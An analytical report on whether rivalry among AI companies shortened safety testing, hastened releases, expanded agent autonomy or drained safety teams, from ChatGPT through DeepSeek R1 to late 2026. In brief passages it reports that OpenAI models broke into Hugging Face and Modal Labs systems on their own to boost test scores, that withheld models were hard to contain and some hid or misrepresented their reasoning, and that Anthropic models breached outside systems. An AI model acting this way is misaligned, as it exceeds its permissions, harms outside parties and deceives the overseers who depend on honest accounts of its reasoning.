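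This partly explains why help with complex systems is harder to arrange during a race. American and Russian laboratories began working closely together in the 1990s, and the Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* credits this cooperation and each country's own efforts with more than two decades of better security for nuclear materials. Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) describes how scientific contacts with China began after the political opening of the early 1970s and extended to nuclear safety. But the United States did not share PALs with China in the 1990s, when accusations of Chinese spying at American weapons laboratories destroyed much of the trust that such help required.

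AI developers could face the same difference. A company can publish a test for dangerous behavior without giving up much of its lead, but helping a rival secure its models against theft might require access to the rival's systems and reveal how the company protects its own.

American and Chinese scientists can sometimes keep talking after their governments stop. The two countries opened a joint nuclear security center outside Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, but experts from both countries met at the center again in July 2026.

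## What changed after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025?

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its AI model R1 on January 20, 2025. Many people compared it to Sputnik, the satellite that changed American beliefs about Soviet missiles within days. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, the council's president, Michael Froman, recalled "a fair degree of panic" in Washington.

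The release of R1 is a rough test of the common-cause claim. Perceived competition rose sharply within a week, so if competition drives the four choices, they should have become riskier soon afterwards. But R1's effect is hard to isolate, because Donald Trump became president on the day it came out and revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI within hours. AI companies had also scheduled several product launches for the following weeks before R1 came out.

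### What R1 was and what it cost

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1 in September 2024, and R1 performed about as well.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1 from V3, a general model it had released in December 2024. DeepSeek gave V3 mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, so nobody had to write out solutions for it to imitate. On a hard high-school mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This first version was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and further training. It published the method and let anyone download the finished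 model.

The low cost attracted the most attention. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for V3 cost about $6 million. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that this was close to what one should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. He also thought that V3 was enough weaker than American models about a year older to justify another twofold saving. Together, these meant V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as those models. That would put their cost at about $48 million each, and Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars on its comparable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

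The $6 million also left out research, failed experiments and most of the hardware. According to reports that Amodei could not confirm, DeepSeek had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. Amodei was defending American companies and export controls on chips, so he had reasons to play down the savings. But he told the Council on Foreign Relations he was worried that a Chinese company had, for the first time, matched the engineering of the leading American ones.

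### A change in beliefs

Amodei thought V3 was the real innovation, but few people outside the industry had noticed it in December. R1 drew far more attention, possibly because users could see its reasoning, which was hidden in o1. DeepSeek's app became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store over R1's first weekend.

On Monday, January 27, Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value, the largest loss in its history, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to DeepSeek AI hype*. Gul puts the total loss for American technology stocks at $1 trillion. Investors had assumed that better AI would need ever more computing power, and R1 seemed to undermine that. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling", because companies usually spend the savings from cheaper training on training better models.

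Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) reported the first political reactions. Trump called R1 a "positive development" and "a wakeup call for our industries". House Speaker Mike Johnson complained that "they're now trying to get a leg up on us in AI", apparently meaning DeepSeek. Two days after the market fell, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China.

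The most direct evidence on the four choices came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'* quotes his post from that Monday night, in which he called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and added "we will pull up some releases". Altman was saying that DeepSeek's success would make OpenAI release some products sooner.

R1 may have raised race intensity less than these reactions suggest. A closer rival makes a lead harder to keep, but if a small company can cheaply match the best models, being first is also worth less. The fall in share prices can be read as a sign of this. In Gan's model, developers slow down when the prize is smaller. The leading companies kept increasing their spending, so they evidently did not conclude that the prize had shrunk.

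### Did release dates move, and did agents get more freedom?

Altman's promise is easy to check against what was known before January 27.

| Product | Released in 2025 | What was public before the market fell |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites | January 23 | Press reports in November 2024 gave January as the launch month |
| o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model | January 31 | Altman had announced it in December for around the end of January |
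| Deep research, OpenAI's agent for writing research reports | February 2 | No date |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | February 24 | No date |
| o3, OpenAI's full-size reasoning model | April 16 | Altman had said it would follow shortly after o3-mini |

BGR, a technology news site, suspected that Altman meant o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled. If so, OpenAI did not release it early. The small version appeared on schedule, and the full one came out in April, after Altman had canceled its separate release in February and then changed his mind. OpenAI may have hurried deep research, but it had published no planned release date, so nobody outside the company can tell. The remark is good evidence that Altman wanted to move faster, but weak evidence that OpenAI did so.

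R1 had a clearer effect on how open OpenAI was. On January 31, Altman said on Reddit that OpenAI would show users more of its models' reasoning, and gave "credit to R1 for updating us". OpenAI did so within a week. It had hidden the reasoning partly to protect its competitive advantage, so here competition led to more disclosure. Altman also said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models. In August it released models that anyone could download, its first open language models since 2019. R1 may therefore have prompted a riskier kind of release, since a developer can't withdraw a model that people have downloaded. But Altman still postponed the release twice, the second time to run more safety tests.

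AI agents gained autonomy in 2025, but R1 doesn't explain the first steps well. Operator came out before the market fell, and Anthropic had let its models operate a computer since October 2024. R1 was also mainly a model for answering questions, so it didn't compete directly with agents. Technical progress explains the timing better. Training on tasks with checkable results works for agents that write code as well as for mathematics, and Amodei noted that several companies were already expanding such training when R1 appeared. But R1 also contributed to this progress by making the technique easier to copy, so the effects of technical progress and competition are hard to separate.

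### American policy on testing

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In July 2024, six months before R1, Trump's Republican Party promised to repeal it. On January 23, Trump ordered officials to write an AI action plan within 180 days. That was also before the market fell, so R1 can't have caused either decision.

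At the Paris AI summit in February, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He warned other countries about cheap technology from authoritarian states, a warning that R1 made more topical. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. But the administration was already hostile to AI regulation, and the French hosts had chosen to emphasize investment over safety well before R1's release.

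In June the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which tests models for the government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It continued to test models, with more emphasis on national security and foreign models. The action plan, *Winning the Race*, was published in July. It called for removing regulations that slow AI down, but also recommended government tests for national security risks and research on controlling AI systems. The plan also directed CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models and reported in September that they lagged behind the best American ones.

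R1 probably contributed to this new testing of Chinese models. It gave supporters of government testing an argument that an administration focused on China could accept. In March, Amodei urged the government to keep its testing capacity, partly so that it could test DeepSeek's models. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, he had discussed how readily those models produced information about bioweapons. Greater perceived competition thus led to more testing of the rival's models, while the change of government had already weakened the rules for American developers.

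These policies don't show whether companies tested less. At least one company, Anthropic, added protections as its models improved. Amodei said in March 2025 that its models might soon reach the level at which Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards against misuse for weapons. Anthropic adopted those safeguards in May with Claude Opus 4.

### R1 as an argument against slowing down

No frontier developer was pausing development in January 2025, so R1's release could at most make a future pause less likely. The evidence that it did is mostly what people said.

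Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that laws could restrain companies in the United States and its democratic allies, but that with two sides racing for such a valuable technology "it's hard to imagine them slowing down significantly". His pessimism came from the technology's economic and military value, which did not depend on R1. He thought strong evidence of AI systems acting against human interests might make cooperation with China possible.

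People also used R1 to argue for policies they already had in mind. Amodei had called for stronger export controls a few weeks before its release, and afterwards he wrote that they were "even more existentially important". Others concluded from R1 that export controls had failed and the government should drop them. In a March submission to the White House, OpenAI cited DeepSeek as proof that the American lead was narrowing, and asked for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train on copyrighted material. Companies would have wanted both even without a Chinese rival. The many references to R1 in such documents therefore show that it was a persuasive argument, but not that it changed anyone's plans.

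### How far behind are Chinese models?

In January 2025, Amodei judged that DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 was about 8 months behind the leading American models. The two estimates used different methods, but they give little sign that the gap had closed.

Other measures show a steep fall in the performance gap. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. A percentage gap in scores can shrink while the lag in months stays the same, for instance when the best models are close to the maximum score.

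The size of the American lead also depends on the task. In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building the visible part of websites. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) wrote that it had "all but erased" the American lead. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then tested how well Kimi K3 could attack computer systems. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, but it did much worse than the best American models. CAISI cautions that this estimate rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks.

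The headlines may intensify the race more than the careful estimates do, because a developer that believes its lead has vanished will feel more pressure than one that believes it is eight months ahead, whichever belief is correct.

### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026 the US government offered distillation as a different explanation for how Chinese companies had kept up. Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, on a stronger model's answers. The technique is common, and a modest amount of material can be useful. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages for training one of Alibaba's models. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using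 their models' output to build competitors.

DeepSeek was already suspected of copying American models when it released R1. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI in 2024, and Trump's AI adviser David Sacks spoke of "substantial evidence" when R1 came out. The White House made a broader accusation in April 2026. On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models by sending them millions of requests, often through intermediaries that hid who was sending them. The agencies called this practice, known as distillation,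 the "core" of the companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the cost of the data. The Associated Press (2026) reported that China rejected the accusations the next day.

The accusation of distillation is weaker for the original R1 than for DeepSeek's models in general. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after January 2025, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. The list also omits o1, the model R1 most resembled. R1's main training in mathematics and code rewarded correct answers and did not need another model's output, although output from American models could have entered the training through V3 or the examples of readable reasoning.

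No one has shown how much of the gap distillation closed. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several, including better engineering and algorithms. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector. Prominent American developers have in turn built products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026).

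The answer affects two of the four choices. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, each American release helps them catch up, so developers protecting a lead have a reason to release later or to fewer customers. A pause would also give up less of that lead than its opponents fear, because the followers would have no newer American models to learn from. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. But if Chinese companies catch up mainly through their own engineering, they would keep closing the gap while the Americans waited.

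If a crackdown on distillation succeeded, the gap should widen, which would help to settle the matter. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap might reach nine months. However, Washington had announced tighter limits on chip sales to China that same month, and a shortage of chips would also widen the gap.

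## Have AI companies tested less, released sooner and granted more autonomy because of rivals?

The release of DeepSeek's R1 was a single event, and Altman's promise to bring releases forward had little visible effect on release dates. There are more cases from the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, including some in which companies became more cautious.

The timing of a release soon after a rival's launch is weak evidence that the rival prompted it. Suppose a company has four rivals, each of which makes six major launches a year at random times. The chance that at least one of them made a major launch in the week before any given date is 1 − (1 − 7/365)²⁴, or about 37%. Observers could therefore mistake many coincidences for responses to rivals.

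Company documents and insiders' accounts are better evidence, but they have different weaknesses. A company can't easily disown its own documents, but it chooses what to put in them. Named insiders risk their reputations, though many speak only after leaving on bad terms. Anonymous insiders may know more, but outsiders can't check what they say.

| Date | What the company did | Rival move before it | Evidence of a link |
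|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2023 | Google announced and opened its chatbot Bard | OpenAI released ChatGPT | Reports of an internal "Code Red"; timing |
| May 2024 | OpenAI launched GPT-4o after rushed safety tests | Google scheduled a conference for the next day | Anonymous insiders; timing; OpenAI denies it |
| September 2024 | OpenAI released a preview of o1 despite staff objections | No single move, but OpenAI was courting investors | An anonymous insider; OpenAI defends the release |
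| January 2025 | OpenAI launched its agent Operator | Anthropic had let its models operate a computer | Timing only |
| April 2025 | OpenAI released o3 after giving some testers only days | Google, Meta and xAI were competing with it | Anonymous testers |
| December 2025 | OpenAI released GPT-5.2 | Google released Gemini 3 | Anonymous insiders; an executive denies a direct link |
| December 2025 | OpenAI postponed work on agents | Google released Gemini 3 | Leaked memo |
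| August 2026 | OpenAI delayed its model Astra | None known | None; OpenAI cited the risk of hacking |
| October 2026 | Anthropic told investors it needed AI-driven research to compete | Rivals were pursuing the same goal | Securities filing |
| November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI kept stronger models unreleased | None known | None; insiders cited safety |

Most of these events concern OpenAI, possibly because more of its staff talk to reporters. The evidence is therefore stronger for OpenAI than for the whole industry.

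### Google's response to ChatGPT

Google had demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but had not released it widely when ChatGPT appeared. Google then declared a "Code Red", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten its search engine (Goldman, 2025). Google announced Bard, based on LaMDA, on February 6, 2023, and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain six weeks later.

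Google already had the main technology for well over a year, so technical progress is a poor explanation for this timing. ChatGPT threatened Google, but it also showed that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would forgive its mistakes, which would have interested even a company with no rivals. Pichai's warning suggests that the threat mattered, but it doesn't show how much.

### Shorter gaps between models

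OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o 14 months later, with only smaller updates in between. It released a preview of o1 four months after GPT-4o, o3 seven months after that, and GPT-5 nearly four months after o3. GPT-5.1 came three months after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 came one month after GPT-5.1.

Anthropic has also sped up its releases. It released Claude 3 in March 2024, eight months after Claude 2. After releasing Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, it released at least four more major models by the end of September 2026: Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable. That is an average of one every two and a half months or less.

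Some of this acceleration comes from selling smaller improvements under new version numbers. Developers can do this because they have learned to improve an existing model by training it further instead of starting from scratch. Even without rivals, a developer might do the same to keep its subscribers.

Rivalry does give companies a reason to hurry, though. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, puts the half-life of a lead in benchmark scores at six to 12 months. Taken literally, this means a developer that holds back a finished model for three months loses between 16% and 29% of its lead.

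GPT-5.2 is the clearest case of a company bringing a release date forward. Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and on December 1 Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. Sun (2025) cites a report in The Verge that OpenAI then moved the release of GPT-5.2 from later in December to December 9. The model came out on December 11. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the release was not a direct result of the code red, according to *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025).

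Both accounts can be true. OpenAI could not have developed a new model in ten days, but it could have released an almost finished one early. The release probably came two or three weeks early at most. That is too little to explain the shorter gaps between models since 2023, but it could matter a great deal to a safety team that has only a week or two with the final version.

### The rushed tests of GPT-4o and o1

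OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Information suggested the next morning, based on the timing, that OpenAI might have taken some attention from Google. Sources later told Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled*, that OpenAI knew Google was about to present new AI features and chose the date to draw attention away from them.

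One source said that OpenAI's safety teams had only nine days to test GPT-4o, worked more than 20 hours a day and pleaded for more time. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, had sometimes delayed launches for such reasons, but this time she said the date could not change. According to the same source, a researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o might exceed OpenAI's limit for persuasiveness. OpenAI blamed the result on a flaw in the test and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

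The Washington Post reported in July 2024, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that the testing took one week and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the team that ran the tests confirmed that the timing was "squeezed" but said a week was enough. He and OpenAI's leaders had agreed in April that if the tests revealed anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that his team had already tested.

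The week covered OpenAI's new tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Other testing took much longer. OpenAI says more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, or from about ten weeks before the launch to about six weeks after it. OpenAI had held back some multimedia features in May, so the later testing may have concerned those.

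The case is still good evidence of a link between rivalry and testing. OpenAI's representative admitted that time was short, and several insiders attributed this to competition. But competition affected the tests through the launch date, and a later date would have given the testers more time. Nobody reported that OpenAI wanted less testing for its own sake.

The pressure to release a preview of o1 that September was more diffuse. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman overruled staff who thought the model wasn't ready, largely because he wanted to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead. The team that makes a model's answers safer and more helpful normally finishes before a launch, but it was still working on o1 weeks afterward. Two members of the OpenAI board's safety committee called the evaluations rigorous. A company that loses billions of dollars a year would have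 to impress investors even if it had no rivals, but it would not have to show them that its models were better than anyone else's.

Named insiders say less about rivals. William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet launch dates but did not blame a particular competitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, accused the company of "recklessly racing". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that his only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its search engine Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time.

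### From months to days?

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Many outlets, including Chivers (2025) in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, repeated the story without adding independent evidence. In The Decoder's retelling, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3. The newspaper's sources attributed the change to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called it "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

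METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, partly supports the anonymous testers' account. It wrote that it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple tools, as quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have revealed greater abilities. It did not say why its time was short.

Comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates the decline in testing time. The six months were the whole period between the end of GPT-4's initial training and its release, while the few days were the time some testers had with o3. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, almost four months before releasing it, and invited outside researchers to apply for early access. But the released version was not identical to the announced one. OpenAI often tests such intermediate versions, which it says are nearly the same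 as the final models. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

OpenAI attributes the shorter tests to automation. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation surely explains some of the difference, since software can ask a model thousands of prepared questions overnight. The explanation is less convincing for dangers that nobody has thought to ask about. Windows Central, citing the Financial Times, reported that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

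The published results don't settle the matter. OpenAI reported that o3 resisted attempts to talk it out of its safeguards about as well as o1 had, with both scoring 0.97 on one standard test. But a standard test measures how a model handles known attacks, and longer testing would mainly help find new ones.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had not carried out some of its promised tests on its newest models. These tests involve fine-tuning a model, or training it further on a narrow subject such as biology, to estimate how much it could help someone who misused it. OpenAI had apparently done this only with older, less capable models. Days later it revised its safety framework, which sets its required tests. Critics including Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the new version no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. Others welcomed its clearer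 risk categories and its attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards, Fortune (2025) reported. The revision also explicitly allowed OpenAI to relax safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without them.

Outside testing has grown in other ways. American and British government institutes tested o1 before its full release, and their joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) runs to more than 30 pages. OpenAI says it has given independent testers early versions of its models, some without the usual safeguards, so that they can measure underlying abilities. A company could therefore shorten its tests while letting more people take part.

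Less testing can be a precaution. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026 that its models had breached outside systems, and then stopped testing them on cybersecurity problems.

### Late and missing safety documents

Developers usually describe a model's safety tests in a system card or model card, but several cards have appeared weeks or months after the release. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is dated August 8, almost three months after the model's launch. The system card for deep research, OpenAI's agent for writing reports, came out about three weeks after the agent. In 2025, Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks late, and xAI published its card for Grok 4 about six weeks late. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, saying that it was not a frontier model.

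A late document doesn't prove late testing, since someone may have been slow to write up the results. Google had described its early release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental. No insider or document connects these delays to a particular rival. The only evidence for a link is the timing, which is very weak evidence when so many releases came close together.

Model cards and system cards have become longer. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, from March 2024, has about 40 pages, and its system card for Claude Opus 4, published with the model in May 2025, has about 120. This would be surprising if competition reduced all safety work, but length is a poor measure of safety. More capable models need more kinds of tests, and a developer can describe many short tests at great length.

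### Agents for customers and for research

Agents are so useful that a company without competitors would probably sell them too. By mid-2026, Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of $2.5 billion a year, according to PitchBook. Such a company might have waited longer before launching an agent or required users to approve more of its actions, but the record contains no direct evidence of this.

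Timing is the main evidence that rivals influenced the launch of agents, and one well-documented event is evidence against it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman's "code red" memo of December 2025 told staff to delay work on autonomous agents and advertising and concentrate on ChatGPT. Competitive pressure on OpenAI had risen sharply, but its work on agents slowed while its next model came out sooner. OpenAI put its resources into its chatbot because that was the product Google was threatening. If Google had released a superior coding agent instead, Altman might have moved staff to work on agents.

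AI agents do a growing share of the work of building new models at these companies. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that models that could hardly program four years earlier now wrote most of the leading developers' code. His account describes technical progress more than rivalry.

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public in October 2026 provides a stronger link between competition and AI autonomy. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the company's core plan as having AI build better AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Companies list almost any risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning about competitors is unsurprising. Still, Anthropic is telling investors in a legal document that competition is a reason to let AI do more of its research.

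Companies can also use research agents internally without the checks that precede a public launch. OpenAI's policy requires protection against deceptive or unpredictable behavior when its researchers make heavy internal use of a model it rates as high risk. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted OpenAI had implemented this properly, and others had made a similar complaint in February. Shortly before the July report, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. They did so on their own to raise their scores on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). These accounts do not attribute the alleged lapse in protection to pressure from rivals.

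### Powerful models held back in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld some of their best models in 2026, so competition does not always force companies to release models as soon as possible. By June, Anthropic was using its model Mythos with selected partners to find and repair security flaws but had not released it widely, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. In August, OpenAI briefly delayed Astra because hackers might use it to overwhelm cyber defenders. By late October, Mowshowitz was citing Astra as one reason Anthropic had fallen behind in the third quarter, so a company can give up a commercial advantage by holding back a model.

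In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources said in November that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than those they sold, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. The sources said the models were hard to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use or stop training new ones.

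Most of this evidence comes from anonymous insiders, but the companies' replies partly support it. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Some employees still doubted that such restraint would last, because they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

Competition was intense in November, yet neither company had launched these models, which is good evidence that rivalry alone doesn't determine release dates. But this is only a partial test, because a company loses less by holding back when its main competitor does the same. If one company had released its strongest model, the other might have followed within weeks. Withholding a model also has a competitive benefit, since rivals can't distill it without access.

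A company that keeps a model internal can still compete, because its researchers can use the model to build the next one. An unpublished Anthropic model had already produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, so such systems are valuable for research. A company may therefore release a model later but give it more autonomy internally, accepting more of one risk because it has reduced another. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

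At the end of the month, Anthropic adopted a small restriction on this kind of use. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable models. The rule is an experiment, and Anthropic introduced it even though it expects that keeping up with its rivals will depend on AI-driven research.

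### Release dates are tied most closely to rivals

The evidence is strongest for release timing. Google launched a chatbot it had long held back, and insiders say that in 2024 and 2025 OpenAI chose or moved release dates in response to Google. But the changes were small, perhaps days or weeks. The decisions of 2026 also show that a serious enough danger can outweigh the pressure to launch.

Competition's link to testing is weaker and mostly indirect. Competitors influence the launch date, and a fixed launch date leaves less time for tests. If so, developers could relieve much of the pressure by agreeing on a minimum testing period before each launch, even if they still competed as hard in other ways. Automated tests and testing on earlier versions of a model explain part of the shorter testing time, but they don't explain why OpenAI's safety staff asked for more days and didn't get them.

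Of the three choices, granting more autonomy has the weakest link to competition. Customer demand and better models explain most of the growth of agents, and the one sharp rise in competition documented by a leaked memo led OpenAI to postpone agents. Agents that do research may be an exception, because Anthropic presents them as necessary to stay competitive. Easing competition would therefore probably delay some launches and lengthen some tests, but do much less to limit what customers' agents are allowed to do.

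## Did product pressure drain safety teams at AI companies?

A company can weaken its safety work by giving its safety teams too few people and chips, even if it doesn't shorten any tests. Outsiders rarely see this. The best-documented case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which lasted less than a year.

### The promise of 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced the team, which was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI hoped to solve the problem within four years. It planned to build an AI system about as good at this research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute. It therefore promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

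In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that share. Its compute came from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed quarterly, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage prevented more ambitious work. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker in 2026 put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

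The promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI had also promised the compute for work on the problem and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted other teams' work towards the total.

The words "to date" also mattered because AI companies' compute grows so fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute triples annually. Suppose OpenAI's total compute also triples each year, starting from the 2023 amount, and the team gets 5% of that original amount each year. The team's share of the company's compute would be 5% in the first year, 1.7% in the second, 0.6% in the third and 0.2% in the fourth. OpenAI could have kept this version of its promise while the team's share almost vanished. But the team existed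 only in the first year, when its share would have been 5%, so 1% to 2% would still have been too little.

### Products, rivals and a boardroom fight

The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said his team had struggled to get enough compute. Sutskever made no such complaint and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI.

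OpenAI closed the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other parts of the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. According to The Decoder, Altman later defended his changing commitments by saying that things change extremely quickly in AI.

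Leike blamed products rather than competitors. Even a company without rivals would have to choose between using its chips for customers and giving them to safety researchers, because chips that run ChatGPT earn money whether or not Google has a chatbot. Rivalry probably makes products a higher priority, but Leike's statements don't show by how much.

OpenAI's internal politics also played a part. In November 2023 Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Altman, who returned within days after a staff revolt. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after that. Sutskever never came back to work, which left the team without anyone influential enough to argue for its chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, so the fight over control of OpenAI can't explain all of it, but it explains the worsening better than any rival's product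 does.

Lawfare concluded more broadly from the team's closure that OpenAI apparently no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. But closing a separate team doesn't necessarily reduce safety work. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw a possible benefit in moving the researchers into the main research organization, though he agreed that critics had good reason to be skeptical. Safety researchers who work alongside a model's builders can influence it earlier, but they also answer to managers whose main job is to build it.

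### Later closures and departures

Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on responsible AI development, left OpenAI in October 2024, saying he wanted more freedom to publish. The company disbanded his team, which had advised on readiness for AGI.

OpenAI reorganized its safety work again in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that the safety teams would report to a vice president responsible for both research and safety. It was the second such merger in less than two years.

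The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. According to both accounts, which Constantin (2026) gives in *OpenAI preparedness team*, different senior staff now lead the work on different risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The change may have made it harder for anyone to see all the risks together, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI cut its safety staff.

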